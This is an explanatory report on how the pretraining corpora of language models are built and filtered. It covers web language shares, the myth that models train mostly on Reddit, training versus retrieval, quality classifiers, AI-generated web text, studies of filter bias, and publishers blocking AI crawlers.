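In Common Crawl's figures, Russia's .ru is the largest country domain, with 4.6 per cent of pages, followed by Germany's with 4.4 and Japan's with 2.5. The figure for North America is low because most American sites use .com. Sites in other countries use .com too, so the table doesn't show the American share. The counts also under-represent the most important sites, because the crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids overloading any one server.

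Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary by more than a factor of two. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts it at 22 per cent of pages on the million most visited sites in *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026). The two counts use different units, and the observatory argues that earlier methods overstate the share of English because they handle multilingual sites badly. A company that publishes in ten languages might count as one English site even if only a tenth of its pages are in English.

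Common Crawl considers English over-represented in its archive, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to send web addresses to crawl. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Assamese.

For many corpora, the developer's language filter overrides the language mix of the crawl. C4 and the Olmo 3 web pool are English by design, so their remaining imbalance is between English-speaking countries. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 C4 pages were hosted and found 51.3 per cent in the United States. India had only 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 per cent as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is a poor guide to authorship, because an Indian or Nigerian blogger may well rent space on an American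 server. The gap in authorship is therefore probably smaller, but these figures don't show by how much.

### Are models trained mostly on Reddit?

Open corpora contradict the popular claim that much of the training text comes from Reddit. No website, including Reddit, supplied even 1 per cent of C4's tokens. Reddit is also not listed as a separate pretraining source for either of the last two Olmo models.

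In mid-training, Olmo 3 uses multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts and their comments. The team selected forums on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write the questions. These supplied 5.9 billion tokens, or 5.9 per cent of mid-training. That is about 0.1 per cent of all the text the base model trained on, not counting any Reddit material in the web pages. Text seen late in training may influence the model more than its share of tokens suggests, but it is still far from true that the model trained "mostly" on Reddit.

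Reddit is also unlikely to be the main source for a closed model, given the amount of text required. Langlais and colleagues note that Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on 36 trillion tokens. To supply most of them, Reddit would have to provide more than 18 trillion, over twice as much text as Olmo 3's whole filtered web pool. A developer would have to repeat Reddit's posts many times to reach that amount.

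The claim may owe something to GPT-2, since its corpus was made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Reddit still has some influence over which pages are selected. The Olmo 3 quality filter learned to favour plain-language explanations using examples from a Reddit forum.

The widely shared charts that put Reddit at the top of AI's sources appear to measure how often chatbots with web search cite Reddit in their answers. A citation links to a page that the system looked up after the user asked a question, so it doesn't show what the model trained on.

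### Training and retrieval

Looking up pages in this way is called retrieval. *Invisible Source Skew* (DiResta and Klonick, 2026) describes training and retrieval as separate pipelines and points out that a model may look up different sources from those it learned from. Training changes the model's parameters and stops before release, while retrieval leaves them unchanged. In retrieval, the system writes a search query, receives a list of pages, reads some of them and adds their text to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer. A site that blocks training crawlers could still appear in retrieved results, and a site that supplied millions of training tokens might never appear.

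Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, recorded what language models retrieved during the American midterm elections. On each of the 18 days before the vote, they asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races and collected more than 15,750 answers. They logged each model's searches, the pages it found and the pages it cited.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10 per cent of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also used Wikipedia and polls. GPT's most-used news outlet was the Associated Press, Claude's was Yahoo, Gemini's was PBS and Grok's was the New York Times.

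Grok's citations favor the New York Times, but the newspaper supplies only a very small fraction of a web corpus like C4, so a list of citations would be a misleading guide to a training corpus. The study covers one question about one kind of event, for which any model needs recent pages. A model asked about the causes of inflation, for example, may answer entirely from training, without searching.

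### How alike are different developers' corpora?

Open developers use much of the same raw text. Olmo 2, SmolLM3 and Marin all draw on DCLM, a corpus that a research group filtered from Common Crawl. DCLM supplied about 95 per cent of Olmo 2's tokens. SmolLM3 adds text from the FineWeb family, which also comes from Common Crawl. The Olmo 3 team did its own filtering but started from text the DCLM group had already extracted, where available. It also used DCLM's filtered corpus to work out its mix of web topics. Closed developers may have less text in common, since they can buy or collect text that others can't get.

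Language models can often tell apart corpora made from the same archive. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied seven corpora, all filtered from Common Crawl. They trained a small language model to guess which corpus a document came from. Given documents from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, whose makers had used similar filters, it was right 74.8 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for random guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it was right about 88 per cent of the time. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63 per cent on the same two-corpus task, where random guessing would give 50 per cent.

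Much of the difference is in layout. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, the score for C4 against FineWeb fell from 87.4 to 72.4 per cent. A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies, not word order, still scored 63.5 per cent. The corpora also differ in subject matter. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb contain noticeably more advertising than the corpora whose makers also used a trained quality filter.

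These differences affect what a model learns to predict. Mansour and Heckel measured this with perplexity, which is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens. A small model trained on C4 scored 30.5 on unseen text from C4 but 54.8 on text from DCLM. One trained on an equal mixture of all seven corpora, with the same total number of tokens, scored 32.8 on C4 and 33.4 on DCLM.

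The differences also appear in text generated by models trained on these corpora. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three base models, each trained on a different corpus, using a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the correct corpus for 89.2 per cent of this text, almost matching its accuracy on the corpora themselves. The same approach gave rough estimates of each source's share in a model's mixed training data, although it confused C4 with other Common Crawl text.

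None of this is evidence that the corpora differ in outlook. A classifier can tell two corpora apart by where their line breaks fall, even if their politics are the same. Mansour and Heckel called the differences "biases" in an earlier version of their paper, and changed the word to "fingerprints" to avoid suggesting social bias.

Developers' corpora can also overlap after pretraining, if one company trains its assistant on another's answers. Mansour and Heckel gave seven assistants the same prompts from OpenHermes, a public instruction dataset, and trained their small classifier to tell the answers apart. It did well on every pair except OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, where it was wrong 48.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A much larger classifier was still wrong 30 per cent of the time. The pair was much easier to separate on prompts from two other datasets.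 One possible explanation is that DeepSeek trained its model on GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes prompts. To test whether such training could have this effect, Mansour and Heckel trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. The larger classifier's accuracy in telling the Qwen model from GPT-4o fell from 97.4 to 79.8 per cent, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

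## How much of the text is low quality, and does it matter?

Musk and Karpathy both call training text "garbage", but Musk means false or slanted statements and Karpathy means stock tickers and slop. People who build corpora usually call text low quality if it doesn't help a model do well on tests. An estimate of the share of low-quality text is hard to interpret unless its author picks one of these standards.

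### What "quality" can mean

At least five meanings are in use. The last column gives invented examples of poor text that could pass each check.

| Meaning | How developers check it | Poor text that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clean formatting | Rules about punctuation, repetition and line length | A well-punctuated advertisement |
| Resemblance to a reference text | A classifier trained on examples the developer picked | Nonsense in the style of the examples |
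| Educational value | A language model's score for each page | A clear lesson with wrong facts |
| Factual accuracy | Comparison with known answers, which is rare | A false claim about something nobody has checked |
| Usefulness | Test scores of a model trained on the text | Pages that merely look like test questions |

These standards often disagree. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted web pages in the style of Wikipedia and rescored them with the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's corpus of educational web pages. About 7 per cent of the documents would have passed the filter only in the new style. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, found that people's quality ratings had only limited value for identifying good training data.

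### How a classifier filter works

Filtering starts with simple formatting rules because they take little compute. The FineWeb team chose its rules by measuring more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse batch of text from the same crawl, then setting thresholds where the two batches differed. One resulting rule drops any document in which 12 per cent or fewer of the lines end with punctuation.

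A trained classifier then scores what is left. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes how the team built the one for FineWeb-Edu:

1. Llama 3 70B, a large Meta model, scored 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points criterion by criterion. The team told it to focus on school-level knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
2. A small embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that represents its content.
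3. The team fitted a linear regression, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to 410,000 of Llama's scores. It kept the other 50,000 for testing.
4. It rounded the predicted scores to whole numbers and compared several cut-offs. A minimum of 3 gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and other tests, such as choosing the likeliest ending to an everyday scene.
5. The regression scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of processor time.

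If $e(x)$ is the list of numbers for page $x$, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights and constant, the filter keeps the page when

$w \cdot e(x) + b \geq 2.5$

because a prediction of 2.5 rounds up to 3. On the test pages, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82 per cent. That measures agreement with Llama, not with a teacher.

DCLM's filter relies on examples instead of a scale. Li, Fang and colleagues gathered about 200,000 documents of the kind they wanted and about 200,000 random web pages that had passed the formatting rules. The first group came from the OpenHermes instruction data and high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They trained fastText, a classifier that uses words and pairs of words, to tell the two groups apart, and kept the 10 per cent of web pages it rated most like the first group.

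With equal numbers from each group, a perfect classifier would give document $x$ the score

$s(x) = \frac{p_{ref}(x)}{p_{ref}(x) + p_{web}(x)}$

where $p_{ref}$ and $p_{web}$ are the probabilities of drawing that document from the reference examples and from the web. Suppose one kind of text makes up 2 per cent of both groups, and another makes up 0.2 per cent of the reference examples and 0.01 per cent of the web. The first kind scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.95, although the first is ten times as common among the examples. The filter therefore rewards text for being unusual on the web as well as for resembling the examples.

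In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered more and more strictly for its resemblance to a reference set. Scores on school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter, but for most reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that were worse at predicting the reference text itself. Training on filtered web pages could even beat training on the reference text. The filter helps mainly by removing bad web text, so "resembles a good source" is a poor description of what it selects.

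Filtering also lets some bad text through. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) built a classifier modeled on DCLM's and found that many of the documents with a perfect score were noisy or nonsensical.

### How much text survives

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran DCLM's steps on a random sample of its raw pool and measured how much was left after each. The FineWeb figures start after the first round of filtering, and the figure for the looser cut-off comes from *GneissWeb* (2025).

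| Pipeline | After this step | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Raw crawl | 100% |
| | English filter | 28.2% |
| | Formatting and repetition rules | 13% |
| | Deduplication and quality classifier | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | Address, language and basic quality rules | 36 trillion |
| | Deduplication | 20 trillion |
| | Further formatting rules | 15 trillion |
| | Educational score of 2 or more | 5.4 trillion |
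| | Educational score of 3 or more | 1.3 trillion |

The full DCLM corpus kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per cent. The sample probably kept slightly more because a small sample contains fewer duplicates.

The biggest cut in the DCLM pipeline removes text in languages other than English, so these figures don't show that 98 per cent of the web is junk. The formatting rules keep about 46 per cent of the English text, so by that modest standard slightly more than half of the English crawl is poor. The developer chooses how much the last cut removes. Li, Fang and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent because that worked better than keeping 15 or 20 per cent. FineWeb-Edu would have been four times as large with a cut-off one point lower.

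Most of a crawl can be poor text even if most of the corpus made from it is not. In a hypothetical crawl, 900 of every 1,000 tokens are junk. A filter that removes 99 per cent of the junk, and half of the good text by mistake, leaves 9 junk tokens and 50 good ones. The junk share falls from 90 to about 15 per cent, and it falls further if the developer repeats the best pages. Karpathy was describing a leading laboratory's pretraining data, which had presumably been filtered to some extent. The nonsense with perfect scores makes his impression believable, but outsiders can't check how common such documents are in a closed corpus.

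### Duplicates, spam and bad translations

Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a corpus from 2023, were duplicates. Developers now remove most copies, but duplicated pages aren't necessarily low quality. The FineWeb team at first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls, which cut some old crawls by up to 90 per cent. For a crawl from 2013, a model trained on the remaining text performed worse than one trained on the text the team had removed. The remaining text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. One likely reason is that good pages stay online and appear in many crawls, while much spam appears only once. The team switched to deduplicating each crawl separately.

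Spam has no agreed definition, so the closest thing to a count is the amount of text that formatting rules remove. Three of FineWeb's rules, which target unpunctuated, repeated and very short lines, together removed about 22 per cent of the tokens in a deduplicated 2019 crawl. The removed text includes spam, but also menus and probably some poetry.

Machine translation is harder to detect. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examines billions of sentences that appear online in more than one language. More than half appear in at least three, and the low quality of those translations suggests that machines produced them. The collection contains only translated sentences, so this figure does not apply to the whole web. But in languages with few writers online, such translations make up a large part of all the web text.

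Text in smaller languages is also often mislabeled. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had people check samples from 205 collections, each supposedly in a single language. At least 15 contained no usable text, and many had wrong or ambiguous language labels. A developer can therefore list a language as part of its training data when the data contains hardly any of it.

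Estimates of toxic text depend heavily on the method: on C4, the classifier flagged far more documents than the word list did.

### How much of the web did AI write?

About 24 per cent (95 per cent interval: 22.9 to 24.4) of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They studied 5.1 million pages from 71 releases, using one AI detector on every page and a second on the English ones. Because detectors make mistakes, they estimated the error rates from labelled texts and from pages crawled before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and corrected the counts. They then reweighted the sample to match the whole crawl.

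That interval may be too narrow. Even after correction, the estimates for 2019 range from 0.8 to 4.9 per cent for different groups of sites, although the true figure must have been close to zero. The 2026 figure could also be off by a few points. The total includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, so it doesn't measure how much text is low quality.

AI text is least common on sites that, like the Internet Archive, have the most important links pointing to them. It appears on 11.6 per cent of pages in that group, compared with 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, which include many small businesses and personal pages. It is also much less common on government and university sites than on .com sites.

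Existing corpora contain less AI-generated text than today's web does. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies about 11 per cent at the start of that year. Olmo 3's crawls stop at the end of 2024, and DCLM's stop before 2023. A corpus that includes recent crawls will have a larger share, unless its developer removes the AI-generated text.

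Crawled text has not become less "educational", even though more publishers now block AI crawlers. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples from FineWeb with the FineWeb-Edu model. The share of tokens scoring 3 or more averaged 8.3 per cent before 2022 and 9.7 per cent since. But if the model gives higher scores to text written like Wikipedia, it may also give them to tidy chatbot prose.

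### Do filters produce better models?

The cleanest way to test whether low-quality text matters is to train models that differ only in their data. The FineWeb team trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, one on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and the other on the same amount from FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would give 25 per cent, the FineWeb model scored 33 per cent and the FineWeb-Edu model 37. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 46 and 57 per cent.

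Li, Fang and colleagues compared many filters using models with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored each model by its average on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Formatting rules and deduplication alone gave 27.5, and adding the fastText filter gave 30.2. Instead keeping the pages that other sites link to most gave 26.1, which is worse than adding no filter.

The choice of reference examples made a bigger difference. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the examples were the instruction data and Reddit explanations, compared with 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. Adding Wikipedia, books, papers and code to the training text raised the score of a small model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of one trained on DCLM from 31.1 to 29.9.

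Leaked test questions don't explain these results. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed the overlaps they could find with MMLU and trained again, the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. A more serious objection is that the examples that worked best were questions with clear answers, much like the tests. Filtering can also make a model worse in ways that exams don't measure. The FineWeb model was better at predicting ordinary web pages, Reddit and 4chan than the FineWeb-Edu model, which was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers.

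### Can a large enough model learn from junk?

Karpathy said that the noise somehow washes out at scale. Mohri and colleagues tested this by comparing an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions. They trained models of various sizes on each, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text. The smallest models did best when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample.

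They also added junk to the training text on purpose. Random strings of letters hurt small models, but did less damage to larger ones. Documents with their words in random order helped the 330-million-parameter model after enough training, except when there was eight times as much junk as real text, the highest ratio tested. At that ratio, the model had not yet caught up. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" near "Paris", so the model can learn that the two are connected.

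Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. Suppose the data mixes $k$ unrelated kinds of text. A model with room for $k$ separate patterns can learn each without disturbing the others, but a smaller one can't fit them all. A large model can therefore store the patterns it learns from low-quality text separately, where they do little harm to the others.

Filtering still saves a great deal of computing at current scales. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so the comparison was partly between a lot of text and very little. For the whole of DCLM's raw pool, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would become better for training than text cleaned with formatting rules at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest existing runs. They extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion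 tokens to 240 trillion.

Scale wouldn't correct for false statements, which are Musk's concern. A model trained on many documents that give Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn that. To see how common such errors are, Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23. Supporting documents were at least ten times as common in all four subjects. But this was a very small check of settled textbook facts, and its results can't be extended to disputed political claims.

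### The "brain rot" experiment

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on viral social media posts damages a model. They gave four finished assistants, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, more next-token training on posts from Twitter, now X. The junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens, and every model then had a short round of instruction training.

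When asked to reason step by step, Llama 3 8B answered 72.1 per cent of hard science questions correctly after training on the control posts and 57.2 per cent after training on the junk. Many of its mistakes came from skipping the reasoning. More instruction training and more clean text helped, but neither restored the original score.

The study is weaker evidence about pretraining than its title suggests. Short posts teach a model to write short answers, and an assistant that stops reasoning aloud will get more questions wrong. Length can't be the only cause, because posts that Xing and colleagues selected for popularity alone were also harmful. But when they defined junk by content, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims, the score fell less, from 76.6 to 67.7, and mixing in 20 per cent of better posts restored it. The control posts also changed the models. On one safety test, where a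 lower score is better, Llama's score rose from 61.4 to 83.8 after training on the control posts from the content experiment and to 84.4 after training on the junk, so nearly all of that damage came from training on tweets of any kind.

Developers don't use only tweets in the last stage of training. With 20 per cent viral posts and 80 per cent control posts, the science score was 71.2, less than a point below the control.

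### Can toxic text be useful?

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. Every version had the same set of about 20 billion tokens from C4, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text varied in amount, up to 25 per cent of the total. The C4 text stayed constant, so adding 4chan text did not reduce the amount of clean text. The researchers then prompted the models, scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100 with an automatic tool, and tried several ways of reducing it.

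| Pretraining text | Toxicity of base model | After weak steering | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

Steering means finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushing the model away from that pattern as it generates text. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a model trained on plenty of abusive text represents abuse more distinctly, so steering can suppress it with little effect on anything else. The weakly steered 4chan model was almost as good at predicting ordinary text as the steered C4 model. Stronger steering cut toxicity to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

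The benefit depended on the method and on the share of 4chan text. After training on example answers, the 4chan model's toxicity fell only to 37.6, compared with 39.3 for the C4 model, and steering worked less well once 4chan supplied more than 10 per cent of the text. The models were also small and had little training, so the best share for a commercial model could be quite different, or zero.

The result may not apply to other harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining gave lasting protection, even against later tampering, while filters for toxic text did not. The paper suggests that dangerous technical knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, so a filter can keep it out.

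### Rewriting poor text

Developers increasingly have a language model rewrite poor pages instead of discarding them. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests. In their study, "good" pages have a FineWeb-Edu score of 4 or 5, and "poor" pages have a score of 0 or 1.

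| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Poor pages | 8.8 |
| Good pages | 11.8 |
| Half good pages, half poor pages rewritten as tutorials | 13.0 |
| Half good pages, half good pages rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Only good pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.3 |
| DCLM | 13.8 |

Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten poor ones improved the score, so the poor pages contained something worth learning. Rewritten text worked best when mixed with original web pages. Models trained only on rewritten text did worse on tests of everyday common sense, and even models trained on the mixtures usually scored lower on those tests than models trained on DCLM. For example, rewriting pages as tables with questions greatly improved reading comprehension but lowered the score for choosing the most likely ending to an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come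 from text that resembles the tests.

When asked to turn pages into mathematics problems, SmolLM2 produced messier text than Qwen 3, but its text trained better models, probably because it was more varied. Qwen 3 followed the format every time, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68 per cent of the cases that the team checked. In a larger check, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs began with the word "Problem".

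Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite human knowledge resembles this technique, but it would change the text's claims as well as its presentation. Niklaus and colleagues tried to change only the presentation, but found that a correctly formatted problem could still contain wrong arithmetic or stray from the original page's topic. A model that "corrects" facts as it rewrites could add its own errors, which models trained on its output would then learn.

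## Whose writing is removed by filters and by publishers' crawler blocks?

Filters that raise a model's test scores can still throw out some people's writing much more often than other people's. Website owners also make some writing scarcer by telling AI companies' crawlers to stay away. An auditor can study a filter by comparing the text before and after filtering, but blocked pages never reach the crawl, so researchers have to study the websites instead.

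### C4's list of banned words

The makers of C4 left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues showed that this filter removed a disproportionate share of text in African American English. It also removed harmless pages by gay and transgender writers and by sex educators.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted the documents again, with and without the word list, using a classifier that guesses a text's dialect. They call the varieties of English that many Black Americans speak "African American Language."

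| Documents | Without the word list | In C4 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Labelled African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The gap is large, but the dialect labels are often wrong. Three native speakers read a sample of the labelled texts and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of them. Among the texts the classifier was most confident about, they found such features in only 23 per cent. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of the 37 per cent may be spam, or song lyrics full of swear words. The word list did affect real dialect too, because every grammatical feature that Deas and colleagues tracked, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", became rarer once the list was applied.

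### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) partly on web pages that a classifier had scored for their similarity to books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. To test it, they collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and used each school's ZIP code to look up census data about its neighbourhood.

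Newspapers from larger schools got higher scores, as did those from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas. All the articles come from school newspapers, so the gap can't come from comparing, say, journalism with advertising, but it may come partly from what the students wrote about. Gururangan and colleagues took 10,000 opinion pieces and estimated how much each feature changed the score, holding the others fixed. On a scale of 0 to 100, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points more than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 more. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Together the features accounted for about a third of the variation in scores.

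A filter like this would increase the share of political writing in a corpus, whichever side the writing took. It would also favour text that reads like a big newspaper. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1 per cent of the websites supplied 75 per cent of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most. The filter's scores didn't match ratings of news outlets' accuracy, or literary prizes.

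The study is limited because it covers only schools that used one website template, and because ZIP codes describe neighbourhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles.

### What website owners say about themselves

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected pages that describe a website's owner from 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl, and used them to work out each owner's interests, occupation and country. It then ran ten filters on another page from each site. One filter, a set of rules from the early DeepMind model Gopher, removes pages that are too short or repetitive, or that have too many symbols or too few common English words.

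| Owners grouped by | Lowest share of pages removed by the Gopher rules | Highest share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Subject and occupation affected removal rates far more than region did. When Lucy and colleagues read some of the fashion and shop pages that scored badly on the language filters, they found mostly product names and specifications. The original pages had probably relied on pictures. When a filter drops the page of an illustrator whose work is all images, the corpus loses very little writing, so a high removal rate doesn't always mean a great loss of text.

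The regional gap of 5 percentage points applies only to these rules. Language filters can cause a separate problem for English writers outside the main English-speaking countries, because the filters treat each page as if it were in one language. A page from India that mixes English and Hindi may fail a test for English even if most of its text is useful.

### Tests of newer filters

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They compared 235,490 web documents that their dialect classifier had confidently labelled African American Language with an equal number that it had labelled White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia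 contains so little of the dialect.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the African American texts averaged 510 words or tokens and the others 785. At least one kind of quality filter gives longer texts higher scores, as the school newspapers showed. In C4, human readers also rejected the classifier's confident labels most often. Still, finished corpora show a similar pattern. African American Language makes up about 0.03 per cent of the documents in FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent of those in FineWeb-Edu. These shares rely on the same faulty classifier, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold drop.

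Better filters would only partly solve this. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation higher than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues suggest the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied writing about groups of people rather than writing by them. They ran four filters on English sentences from a 2024 crawl: two word lists, including the one used for C4, and two trained classifiers. The C4 list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5 per cent of sentences coded as being about people who aren't transgender. It flagged 61.4 per cent of sentences about women and 47.3 per cent of those about men. A separate list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than the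 others.

These rates are calculated only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how likely a filter is to remove a sentence. Suppose the four filters together flag 100 out of 1,000 sentences about men, and the word list flags 50 of those. Out of 1,000 sentences about women, they flag 60, and the word list flags 40 of those. The word list's rate would be 50 per cent for men and 67 per cent for women, even though it flagged more of the sentences about men. Stranisci and colleagues may well be right that filters remove more writing about women and transgender people, but these rates can't establish it.

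The researchers also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of those a filter had flagged. Many of the sentences were deliberately chosen because the systems disagreed on them, so this figure isn't the filters' general error rate either.

One of the 500 sentences accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners for its voter drive. None of the filters flagged it, but all three guardrails in the study did. Guardrails are models that screen what users type and what a chatbot writes, so a political opinion can stay in a corpus and still be missing from a chatbot's answers.

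Most of this research sorts text by dialect, subject, place or identity, and provides little evidence on whether filters remove more left-wing or right-wing writing. Stranisci and colleagues leave political belief for a later audit.

### How publishers block crawlers

A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and specifies which pages each one may collect. OpenAI's main training crawler is GPTBot, Anthropic's is ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's is CCBot. A publisher that wants to keep its text out of future open corpora has to block CCBot as well as the AI companies' own crawlers.

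Few sites did any of this before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPTBot would follow such instructions. A year later, Longpre and colleagues published a study of consent to AI training across 14,000 websites. According to Langlais and colleagues, the study found that new restrictions had spread to about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4 within a year. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* puts the figure at 28 per cent for the most actively maintained sources. Many more sites forbid crawling in their terms of service. These terms cover 45 per cent of C4, but crawlers can't follow them automatically because they are written in ordinary prose.

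By September 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot completely, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Among the top thousand, the share was 25.2 per cent. More than 14 per cent of news and politics sites blocked it completely, compared with 4 per cent of shopping sites.

### Which news outlets block GPTBot?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that scores outlets for political bias and factual accuracy. Of these, 34.2 per cent disallowed GPTBot.

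| Rating | Outlets that disallow GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Two studies have found that reliable news sites are more likely than unreliable ones to block AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites and 9.1 per cent of sites known for misinformation blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23 and 4.6 per cent in September 2023. In a set of 9,611 publishers, *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) found that 47 per cent of highly factual outlets and 8 per cent of the least factual did so.

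This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. If its raters tend to see professional, centrist newspapers as more reliable, every study that uses the ratings will reflect that judgment.

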